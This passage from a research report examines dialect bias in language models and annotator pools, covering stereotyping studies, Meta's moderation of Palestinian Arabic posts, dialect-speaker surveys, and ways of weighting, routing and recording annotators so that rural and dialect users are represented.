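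Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles written in these varieties and paired each with a standard German version. Each prompt described two people, Writer A and Writer B, and either included the paired passages or only stated that one person writes in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Bavarian.

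In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five described a trait that Germans often attribute to dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and five described its opposite. The bias score is

share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1.

If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype.

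In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it had to send one job seeker to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. To test the trait "rural", it had to recommend an area of skyscrapers to one home buyer and an area of open fields to the other. A stereotypical choice scored +1 and the opposite choice scored −1.

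Nearly every model followed the stereotypes on nearly every trait. Given the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task, where about 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype. The typical effect was smaller, with an average association score across models of around 0.5 for passages about biography or geography.

The decision scores measure how consistently a model follows a stereotype, not how much the stereotype would count in a real decision. The prompt offers two people and two jobs, and the people differ only in their language, so even a slight bias could produce the same choice every time. A real employer hiring a psychiatrist would also consider whether applicants had a medical degree, and Bui and colleagues didn't test how much dialect matters compared with that. The dialect texts were also encyclopedia articles, which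 few job seekers write in dialect. The models' profiles of dialect writers often included the word "linguist", so the models may sometimes have treated the writer as a language enthusiast.

The models don't seem to have treated dialect as just bad spelling. When Bui and colleagues scrambled about half the words in the standard passages, the models showed less bias than they did with dialect on every trait except friendliness.

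On the "rural" trait, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.78 when given the passages, so it recommended the open fields to the dialect writer about 89% of the time. This has some basis as a guess about a stranger, because dialects are more common outside German cities. But the bias appeared for all seven varieties, including Ripuarian, which covers the traditional dialect of Cologne, a city of more than a million people. A model that usually treats its user as a city dweller might therefore treat a dialect speaker as rural, even one in Cologne.

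Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. In the decision task, the two differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming had the stronger effect in 88% of those. This may be because a prompt with only a label contains nothing else about the writer, while a passage about a river or a composer gives the model other material.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found large effects for African American English in 19 models from nine organisations. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English, then made dialect versions by adding features such as *ain't* and dropping "is". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text.

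| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Did this person attend university? | −6.1 | 14 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
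| Is the message toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first two results are the largest but the easiest to explain away. "Professional tone" is partly a question about convention, and many human readers would give the same answer. "Educated speaker" could refer to the style of the text, and the models' answers about university changed far less. But that smaller change may be because the models rarely answered "yes" to begin with, since the introductions contained nothing about education. The drop in hireability, which was statistically significant in 14 models, is more worrying because an employer might act on it.

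The test is very different from a real hiring decision. One such introduction gives a name and states that the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. That is no basis for deciding whether to hire someone, so the dialect was almost the only evidence the models had. They also read the texts in mixed batches of ten, which may have sharpened the contrast between dialect and standard.

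Checks for racial bias could easily miss this problem. When Törnberg changed only the name in a standard English introduction, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the form of discrimination that is easiest to test. A company that checked its hiring tool only by swapping names could conclude that the tool slightly favoured Black applicants.

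Both studies tested dialect rather than where people live. Their results also matter for training, because developers use models to label data. A model judge that treats dialect as uneducated could give dialect text lower scores before any person sees it.

### Posts removed by mistake

The best-documented case of lost speech comes from social media. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to investigate. In its September 2022 report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users.

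BSR gave two possible causes that involve dialect. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and its automatic Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. The two problems could reinforce each other because the classifiers were trained on reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer misread a Palestinian idiom as a threat, a classifier could learn to flag it wherever it appeared. Bergman and Diab found that annotators in Morocco were stricter with most other countries' posts, which makes the first cause more plausible.

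Reviewers of Hebrew posts rarely faced this difficulty. BSR describes Hebrew as more standardised and spoken mostly in Israel, so reviewers were likely to know the language and the context.

A wrong removal also added a "strike" to the user's account. Strikes stayed unless the user appealed, and they could make later posts less visible. A journalist in Gaza could therefore reach fewer people with reports on the fighting.

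Dialect was only one of several causes. Meta's rules against praising listed terrorist organisations affected Palestinians more, partly because Hamas governed Gaza. Meta had a working classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it detected more Arabic posts automatically. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. BSR didn't estimate how many removals resulted from misunderstood dialect, and it had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules.

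BSR found no intentional bias, but human rights organisations called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate" in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). The dialect problem could exist either way, because Meta can send a post to the wrong reviewer without any ill will.

BSR recommended that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region, and consider building classifiers for particular dialects. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects the system to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. Short posts will be the hardest to assign because they often contain no distinctive words.

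### The work of adapting

Dialect speakers can avoid some of these problems by switching to the standard dialect, but that takes effort. The best evidence on how much effort it takes comes from speech recognition. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people about what they do when a voice system fails to understand them. The survey covered four American communities: mostly Black participants in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, mainly Caribbean Hispanic and Black participants in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson.

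About 83% of participants said they repeat themselves. In Atlanta, 58% said they change the way they speak, and at the other three sites 60% said they change their words. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. About half of all participants (49.8%) said they stop using the technology, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson.

The emotional harm can be greater than the lost time. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one participant in Atlanta said. Others knew that the system hadn't been designed for people like them, yet still blamed themselves when it failed.

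These percentages don't show how much of the effort is due to dialect, because Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of standard speakers, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants. "Stop using technology" was one answer to a question about what people do when a system fails, so it could mean giving up on one request rather than for good. The participants were not a random sample of their communities. Many were students or lived in large cities, so the survey provides little evidence about rural speakers.

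Unlike speech, typing carries no accent, and many people learned to write only in the standard. For them, typing a question in the standard may take less effort than deciding how to spell the dialect, though someone who left school early could find the standard much harder. There is also less evidence about text chatbots. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested models on expressions from Quebec French and argues that speakers must either pay for a commercial model or give up their dialect to get good results. It bases this on the models' scores, not on observations of what people in Quebec do.

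Asking a model for dialect doesn't always work. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) includes a conversation in which someone asks GPT-4o to chat in Egyptian Arabic. The model agrees, then continues in standard Arabic until the person complains. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model may do better.

### Which tools do dialect speakers want?

In autumn 2023, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, most of them in Germany, for *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024). Respondents rated how useful various tools would be for their dialect. There was more demand for tools that understand dialect than for tools that reply in it.

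| Tool | Useful if it understands dialect | Useful if it replies in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Respondents also supported software that transcribes spoken dialect, with 61% in favour of standard German output and 58% in favour of dialect output. However, 59% opposed spellcheckers. Several people said they wanted their spelling to reflect exactly how their own village or region speaks, and didn't want software to replace it with an arbitrary standard. Some respondents also worried that a machine's dialect wouldn't be accurate enough.

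Preferences varied by region. Among Swiss respondents, whose dialects have high prestige, 87% wanted voice assistants that understand dialect. Speakers of Low German, a declining regional language in northern Germany, were more in favor of chatbots that reply in their language than Austrians and other Germans were. One reason may be that a language with few speakers left needs more places where people can use it.

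Blaschke and colleagues recruited partly through dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists were more enthusiastic about most tools, but leaving them out barely changed how the tools ranked. The larger uncertainty is that people were rating imaginary tools. Someone may call a dialect chatbot useful for the community without wanting to use it, or dislike the idea and then enjoy a good one. The survey recorded region but did not compare cities with villages.

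*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans on which variety of English a model should use in seven situations. Most answers favoured either standard English or a switch that lets the user choose. People preferred standard English for email and were more open to a model automatically matching the user's variety in text messages. Most participants had attended college, and all were familiar with African American English.

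It is less clear what Arabic speakers want. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) argues that researchers should ask people in different regions what they want before building anything for them. The paper also suggests that the same person may prefer standard Arabic, a local dialect, and English or French in different situations.

### Should a model reply in dialect?

A developer could have the assistant use a shared standard with everyone, understand dialect but reply in the standard, or reply in the user's own variety. None of these choices determines what advice to give. An assistant could recommend the repair app in perfect Upper Egyptian Arabic, but that would not help a villager who needs somewhere to store the meat.

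A shared standard is practical because everyone who has been to school has learned it, developers can test it thoroughly, and an assistant that sticks to it avoids imitating anyone's dialect badly. But if users have to write in the standard too, dialect speakers do all the adapting. It is also debatable how shared the standard is, since one country's standard can replace another's. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* cites an observer who found that ChatGPT often slipped back into American English when asked to keep to standard British English.

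An assistant that understands dialect but replies in the standard language fits the German survey results best. People could speak naturally and get an answer that is easy to read, without a clumsy imitation of their dialect. The objection is that this still treats dialect as something to tolerate but not to use. A Low German speaker who hopes to hear more of the language would gain little from such an assistant.

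Better understanding may not prevent stereotyping either. Bui and colleagues found that larger models usually showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family, and that naming a dialect usually increased the bias. A model that gets better at recognising Bavarian could also stereotype Bavarians more consistently, so developers would have to test how it judges speakers as well as how well it understands them.

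In an experiment reported in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English on average preferred an assistant that used standard English to one that used their dialect. They answered hard questions about short videos and could accept or reject each assistant's suggestions. Those who noticed the dialect relied slightly more on the standard assistant (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it slightly more (0.19), and their overall preference for it was stronger (0.44). Supporters of matching can point to the speakers who said the dialect assistant was relatable or more fun.

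Some participants thought the dialect assistant was mocking or stereotyping Black people. One objected to hearing the dialect from a machine, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Others called the dialect "improper" English, so part of the preference for standard English may reflect the same prejudice that the models show. That doesn't give a developer the right to overrule that preference. People may have good reasons to want formal language from a machine, and many found the standard assistant clearer.

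In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that used African American English to different degrees. Twelve students who regularly used the dialect rated text chatbots, and the standard English version scored best on every measure. The version with the strongest dialect scored worst, probably because the models produced it mainly by respelling words. Raters also noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, and an African American voice improved the ratings when the wording was standard or lightly dialectal. People may therefore welcome a familiar voice but not exaggerated grammar and spelling, although a dozen students at one university can't establish this.

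Neither experiment fully tested matching, because the participants hadn't spoken to the assistant in dialect. Basoah and colleagues' participants clicked buttons, and the raters in the other study watched conversations in which the user had a standard American voice. An assistant that starts using African American English unprompted is making an assumption about the user. Replying in kind to a user's own dialect might seem less presumptuous, but it might also seem more like mockery, and we can't tell which from these studies.

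Models can produce dialect that many speakers accept. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge text by three models and by people, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they disagreed that the models' continuations of interviews were mocking, with scores between −0.46 and −0.74. But Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the human originals. The models also tended to overdo the dialect. GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 for containing dialect features, while real speakers' words scored 0.18. Even when the average score is good, individual outputs can fail, and an assistant with millions of users would produce many such failures.

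*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a similar problem. Native speakers found dialect text exaggerated and often antiquated when it was made by applying grammatical rules to standard text. The paper also warns that dialect features people use themselves aren't always suitable in a model's reply. A user who writes *ain't* to a friend may not want it in an explanation of a tax form.

Matching also requires a choice of dialect. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) had 76 dialect speakers, most of them from Upper and Lower Bavaria, rate AI-written Bavarian. Those from Upper Bavaria, which includes Munich, gave higher ratings than those from Lower Bavaria. One of the researchers is from Upper Bavaria, so the result may reflect the choice of examples. But it shows how an assistant could add a "Bavarian" setting and still favour the region around the largest city. Similarly,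 an "Egyptian" setting would probably produce Cairo Arabic, which, for many villagers in Upper Egypt, is no closer to their own speech than what they hear on television.

The switch that Sandoval and colleagues' participants favoured would remove the need to guess who the user is. It would also let the same person choose standard Arabic for a letter to a ministry and dialect for a question about a refrigerator. Developers would still have to choose a default for people who never open the settings, and offer more than one dialect per country.

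## How can the skew be measured and corrected?

To find out whether a pool leans towards the city, a developer would have to record not only the annotators' country but also where they grew up, where they live now, how big both places are and which dialects they speak. A villager who moved to Cairo last year and someone born there both have Cairo addresses, but they may well choose different answers to the refrigerator question.

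### What to record about annotators

Annotator records need separate entries for region and dialect. *CS-Dialogue* (2025), a set of recorded conversations that mix Mandarin and English, lists 30 regions of origin for its 200 speakers and warns against treating region as a dialect label. The largest group, 52 people, came from Sichuan, and some of them may have grown up speaking standard Mandarin. The dataset has no systematic record of home dialects, so it can't show whether they did.

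*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test of how well models handle Arabic dialects, lists its annotators' native variety and residence in separate columns of a table. According to the table, all three annotators for the Saudi part were native speakers of Syrian Arabic living in Syria. They may have been well qualified, since the paper explains that anyone who worked on another country's dialect had lived in that country for 13 to 24 years. But if the table had listed only "Saudi dialect, three annotators", readers would have had no reason to check.

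A much larger Indian project shows how detailed a project's records of its participants can be. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes recording 158,441 people in 165 districts. Local coordinators travelled around each district and signed up at least 800 native residents, balanced by sex and spread evenly across ages 20 to 70. They checked identity documents against each person's postcode and used the phone's GPS to confirm the location. The published records include each speaker's postcode, the languages they know and how long they have lived there. Speakers described pictures aloud, so people who can't read could take part. People from the same district transcribed the recordings.

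VAANI collects speech, not judgements of a model's answers, but its coordinators could also play two spoken answers to a villager and ask which is more useful. They would have to relax the native-resident rule, which excludes anyone who has moved from a village to Delhi.

Annotators' reports of which dialects they speak also need checking. Bergman and Diab point out that many Arabic speakers know another country's dialect passively, often from television, and may think they are fluent in it. Bergman and Diab recommend testing annotators on the dialect and on local events and customs, because most ready-made Arabic tests cover only the standard variety.

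The natural place to publish all this is a data statement, a short document that accompanies a dataset. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) lists the language variety and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators among a data statement's fields. It advises writing the statement while making the dataset, before people forget the details.

### The privacy cost

Rural annotators give up more privacy than urban ones when they answer the same questions. "Woman, 34, university degree" fits many people in Cairo, but perhaps only one in a village of 800. Similarly, *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that removes identifying details from text, notes that living in Rhode Island identifies a person more than living in California does.

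Removing names no longer gives much protection. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents re-identified people in interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published. Re-identification used to take a lot of expertise and manual effort.

A developer could reduce the risk by keeping exact locations private and publishing only a population range, such as "under 5,000 people". It could also ask questions that are less intrusive than a long list of demographic ones. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that questions about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting how they would rate a text. For the refrigerator question, "How far away is the nearest repair shop?" might predict an annotator's choice better than the name of their village, and would reveal less.

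Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic groups did not improve their predictions of individual labels, and they note that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and can then be a needless breach of privacy. This is a good argument against collecting everything, but a weaker one against recording settlement size, because nobody can check whether settlement size matters unless it is recorded.

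### Which population to compare with

Whether a pool looks skewed depends on what counts as urban. The United Nations now applies one method to every country, which UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) calls the Degree of Urbanization. (DESA is the UN's economic and social department.) It sorts places into three groups:

| Type of place | Definition | Share of the world's people in 2025 |
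|---|---|---|
| City | At least 50,000 people | 45% |
| Town | At least 5,000 people, and 300 per square kilometre | 36% |
| Rural area | Everywhere else | 19% |

The threshold for cities comes from UN DESA's *Urbanization at a Turning Point* (2025), and the definition of a town from SunStar's *Nearly half of global population live in cities*.

By this method 81% of people live in cities and towns, but only 58% are urban by their own countries' definitions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show*. A worldwide pool that was 80% urban would therefore look representative by the UN's count and badly skewed by the national ones. The choice matters a lot in Egypt, where many villages have well over 5,000 people living close together. The UN method would count these villages as towns, although their residents may live far from a repair app's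 service area. Three bands are therefore more informative than two.

Dialects are harder, because many censuses don't ask about them. *The Hrunting of AI* (Li and de Wynter, 2026), a study of models and English dialects, could only put the number of Cornish English speakers between 99,754 and 570,300. The lower number is how many people gave their national identity as Cornish in the 2021 census, and the higher is everyone living in Cornwall. A developer who wanted to give Cornish English speakers their proper share of a British pool could set a target almost six times too high or too low.

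The developer also has to choose between all speakers of a language and the current users of its assistant, as in tests of a model's default user.

### Weighting the answers

Survey researchers correct a skewed sample by giving some people's answers more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the standard formula to annotators:

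weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the pool.

Suppose that 40% of a language's speakers are rural, but only 100 of a pool's 1,000 annotators are.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 900 | 100 |
| Share of the pool | 90% | 10% |
| Share of speakers | 60% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.67 | 4 |

If 90% of the urban annotators and 20% of the rural ones pick the app answer, the app answer gets 83% of the unweighted choices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). Weighting lowers its share to 62% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), which is what a representative pool would have given.

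The price is precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise result:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The weights here add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500, half the pool. This raises the margin of error on a percentage near 50% from about 3 points to more than 4.

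The rural result is much less certain, because it still comes from only 100 people. Its margin of error is about 10 points, with or without weights. If half of the rural annotators prefer an answer, the true figure for rural speakers could easily be 40% or 60%. Halving that margin would mean recruiting about 300 more rural annotators, for a total of nearly 400.

Finer weights make the problem worse. Suppose a fifth of all speakers are villagers who left school early, but the pool has only five of them. Each would get a weight of 40 and count as much as 60 urban annotators, so one person's odd taste could noticeably change the assistant.

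Weighting also assumes that the rural annotators in the pool resemble rural people outside it. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weighting, says that every kind of person in the population must have had some chance of being in the sample, and that among people with the same recorded traits, those who took part must not differ in their answers from those who didn't. An online pool probably breaks both conditions. Its 100 villagers all have internet access and are comfortable working online, and many may be graduates. With a weight of 4, each of them represents four villagers, including some who have never used an app.

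Eckman and colleagues tested how weighting affects a trained model. They took 3,000 English tweets that many people had already labelled and simulated two equally common types of annotator, a strict type that was quicker to call a tweet offensive and a lenient type. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each type, while a skewed one had six from the lenient type and three from the strict type. To correct the skewed dataset, they duplicated each of the strict type's labels.

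The models trained on the corrected labels estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as those trained on balanced labels. The skewed labels produced worse estimates, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. But all the models were about equally good at the yes-or-no decision. On hate speech, which was much rarer in the tweets, copying labels didn't help overall, although there were signs that it helped on the tweets that divided people most.

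For a reward model, the estimated share matters more than the yes-or-no decision. In the example above, the app answer wins before and after weighting, so a test that checked only the winner would find no difference. But weighting reduces the gap between the two answers' scores from 1.59 to 0.49, and the assistant's behaviour depends on that gap.

The simulation was simpler than real life, because only annotator type shifted the labels and the researchers knew every annotator's type. Eckman and colleagues warn that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the labels, and that annotators sometimes misreport their traits. They did not simulate city and village annotators or test preference data.

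Even with perfect weights, everyone gets one standard answer. If 62% of preferences favored the app answer, an assistant trained with β at 0.1 would still give that answer more than 99% of the time. A 50/50 pool could also produce a lopsided assistant.

So weighting is worth doing, since it is cheap and needs no new labels, but it can't replace recruitment.

### Sending text to people who understand it

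When annotators disagree because some of them can't follow the dialect, the obvious remedy is to send each text to a speaker of its dialect. Native speakers of some dialects are hard to find, though, so a project needs to know which texts require them.

Keleg and colleagues propose sorting Arabic text in two steps. First, a model gives each sentence the dialect score from their study of agreement, where 0 is standard Arabic. Sentences with low scores can go to any Arabic speaker. If a sentence scores high, software then identifies its dialect and sends it to a native speaker of that dialect.

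Their evidence comes from the 15 datasets, in which annotator agreement mostly fell as sentences became more dialectal. The pattern held with 4 or 20 bands of sentences instead of 10, and without the sentences closest to the standard. The amount of work the method would save depends on the text. About 63% of the comments in a set from Al Jazeera's website scored below 0.1, compared with only about 10% in a set of YouTube comments. Any Arabic speaker could label comments that score this low.

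Under this plan, software would probably send many sentences with middling dialect scores to the wrong annotators. In two of the three datasets where annotators named the dialect, they agreed least on these sentences, which contain enough dialect to confuse an outsider but too little to show where the writer comes from. Annotators therefore need a way to pass them on. Bergman and Diab recommend letting annotators skip texts outside their expertise and using the skipped texts to improve the sorting.

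Keleg and colleagues haven't tried the method on a live project. Abu Farha and Magdy's sarcasm study is a reason for caution, because native speakers in that study often did no better than outsiders.

A dialect score can't separate city from village either, because Cairo Arabic and Upper Egyptian Arabic both depart from the standard. A system that sorts by country would put both in an "Egyptian" queue, where a Cairo annotator might well label the villager's text. Bergman and Diab accept that languages can always be divided further, with no clear place to stop. If money is short, they would rather a project cover fewer varieties well than many badly.

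Routing also solves only misunderstanding. The two answers to the refrigerator question are in plain standard Arabic, so both would score near 0 and go to any annotator. Everyone would understand them, but annotators from Cairo would still choose the app. For questions like this, a developer would have to route by subject instead, sending anything about transport, repairs, clinics or farming to a panel that includes villagers.

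### Can a small dialect supply enough judges?

Li and de Wynter provide the strongest evidence on whether this is feasible for a dialect with few speakers. They rewrote about 1,000 prompts in African American English, Yorkshire English, Cornish English and Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle and the surrounding area. For comparison, they included West Frisian, a separate language closely related to English. Four models answered in the variety of the prompt, and three native speakers of each variety checked the answers against six criteria, including dialect, grammar and local units of measurement. An answer had to meet all six to pass.

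The study measured agreement between the annotators with AC1, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Five models then judged the same kind of answers.

| Variety | Agreement between people (AC1) | Claude Opus 4.1 answers that passed | Average accuracy of the model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 97.6% | 79.6% |
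| Geordie | 0.67 | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 39.0% | 76.6% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 58.3% | 55.5% |

In the four dialects, the model judges did best where people agreed most. Li and de Wynter argue that small dialects have few speakers and no fixed spelling, so annotators disagree about what good dialect looks like and models have no shared standard to learn.

Part of the pattern may come from AC1 itself, which tends to be high when nearly every answer gets the same label. About 92% of the answers in African American English passed, and two people who each passed 92% of answers at random would have an AC1 of about 0.83. For Cornish, where about 40% passed, two people passing answers at random at that rate would have an AC1 of 0.08. The gap between 0.98 and 0.51 therefore probably exaggerates how much more the African American English annotators shared a standard.

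The judges' accuracy has a similar problem. GPT-5-mini recognised none of the good Cornish answers, but was still right 54.2% of the time because so many of the answers were bad. The average accuracy of 55.5% for Cornish is hardly better than a judge would get by rejecting every answer. West Frisian also complicates the argument, since its annotators agreed less than the Geordie ones but the model judges did far better on it. Li and de Wynter suggest that models learn a clearly separate language more easily than a dialect that differs subtly from the standard.

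The models' mistakes in the Cornish dialect of English were often basic. Annotators commented 212 times that an answer was in the wrong variety, such as the Celtic language Cornish instead of the dialect. In Cornish dialect and Geordie, the models also used Scottish or northern words where they didn't belong.

Li and de Wynter trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to imitate the annotators' verdicts. On Cornish, training raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 70.0% and its agreement with people from 0.15 to 0.40. More than half of the accuracy gain probably came from programming questions, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points. Training did not significantly improve the model's results on Geordie.

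They also tried preference training, but only on Cornish, and report that it lowered accuracy by 17.3 points and agreement by 0.27. The published scores are consistent only if these drops are measured from the judge trained on people's verdicts. The preference-trained judge would then have 52.7% accuracy and an agreement of 0.13, slightly worse than with no training. This suggests that a developer with few dialect speakers should first have them mark answers as good or bad, and leave comparisons until later, though one attempt with one small model and about 200 test answers doesn't prove that preference training fails on dialects.

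Finding the right people is harder than paying them. The annotators earned at least $25.40 an hour. At that rate, if each verdict took three minutes, three people could each judge 1,000 answers for a total of about $3,800, a trivial sum for a large developer. But three people can't show whether Cornish speakers in Truro and on a farm near Land's End prefer the same answers.

The study compared dialects, not cities and villages. Geordie, which is spoken in a large urban area, did much worse than Yorkshire English, which has both city and country speakers. How urban each dialect is therefore doesn't explain the order of the results.

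### A reward model for each group

A developer could train a separate reward model for each group instead of adjusting the pool. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using the English-language choices in the PRISM dataset.

Their method compares each choice by a country's annotators with the scores of a general reward model. It drops most of the choices that the general model already predicts, because they teach it nothing new about the country. The others get a weight, which in its simplest form is

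weight = e^(general score of the chosen answer − general score of the rejected answer),

up to a maximum of 1. A choice that the general model finds only slightly surprising counts almost fully, and one that it finds very surprising counts for little. Oh and colleagues reason that strong disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

The gains were small on average. With one small reward model, the general version predicted 58.6% of people's choices in the seven countries. Ordinary further training on each country's choices raised this to 62.1%, and the new method raised it to 63.4%. With a larger and more recent reward model, the three figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and at best 63.0%. Mexico gained the most, with the new method outperforming ordinary training by nearly 7 points in one version of the small model.

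The weights could work against villagers, because a villager's correction would count for less the more one-sided the original pool was. If the general reward model learned from the pool in which the app wins 83% of the time, a villager's choice of the neighbour answer would get a weight of about 0.2 (0.17 ÷ 0.83). If the pool had been more urban still, and the app had won 95% of the time, the weight would be about 0.05.

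The results suggest this is a real concern. Oh and colleagues separately tested choices where a country's annotators had disagreed with the general model. The tuned version of their method matched the annotators' choices only 28.7% of the time, compared with 27.4% after ordinary training. They treat a very high score as a warning sign, since the model may have learned the country's most extreme views. That is reasonable for opinions on controversial subjects, which make up much of PRISM, but less reasonable for advice about a refrigerator, where a villager who strongly disagrees with people in Cairo may be right.

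Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide minorities within it. They did not test city and village speakers separately, and no one seems to have published such a test of any group-specific reward model. PRISM would be poorly suited to one because some of the seven countries had only a few dozen participants.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Projects that collect several labels per answer usually reduce them to one, often by majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested what information this discards. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender, with about three people per answer. They then trained seven models to be less toxic, handling the same ratings in five ways.

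| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The extra data doesn't fully explain this, since averaging left only one rating per answer and did nearly as well. Using only unanimous answers did poorly, but that result is less informative because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left very little training data.

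However, a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model fits a minority better. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and the study didn't test whether the people a majority vote would have overruled were happier with the results.

In the same study, Ali and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment of changing only the annotators. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. So the make-up of a pool can have a small but measurable effect on a model's behaviour.

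Ali and colleagues recorded country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but did not compare regions or settlement sizes. An experimenter could repeat their study with city people and villagers without new methods, but the candidate answers would have to differ in what they assume about the user.

Ali and colleagues also found that ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. A scale would suit the refrigerator question too. Someone in Cairo might rate the neighbour answer 3 and the app answer 4, while a villager might rate them 5 and 1. The ratings would show how much more the choice matters in the village.

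### Telling the model where the user lives

Any remedy that produces one standard answer will disappoint some users, unless the answer covers both cases. If the reward model is given each annotator's location and the assistant is given the user's, the assistant can learn two answers. With the same preferences as before, it would give the app answer in the city and the neighbour answer in the village, so about 90% of city users and 80% of villagers would get the answer they prefer.

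The assistant may learn a stereotype of the villagers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's answers to a European survey with the answers of models given a matching description of each person, and found that people with the same background differed far more than the models' versions of them did. The traits in the descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, but about 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers to 15 questions also varied in only about five independent ways, compared with nearly ten for people.

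In that study, models imitated people rather than advising them, and it didn't test the effect of region separately or compare city and village speakers of one language. But an assistant that exaggerated in the same way might tell all villagers to ask a neighbour, even those who live beside a repair shop. Similarly, in the restaurant experiment in American cities, models sent richer users to more expensive places even when everyone had stated the same budget.

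More directly, the assistant could ask about the circumstance that changes its answer, such as "Can a repairman reach you today?" The reply would be more useful than the name of a village, and the user wouldn't have to reveal where they live. The question would also work for a city dweller whose repair app has no free slots. Too many such questions would be annoying, so the assistant would need to learn when its answer depends on the user's reply.

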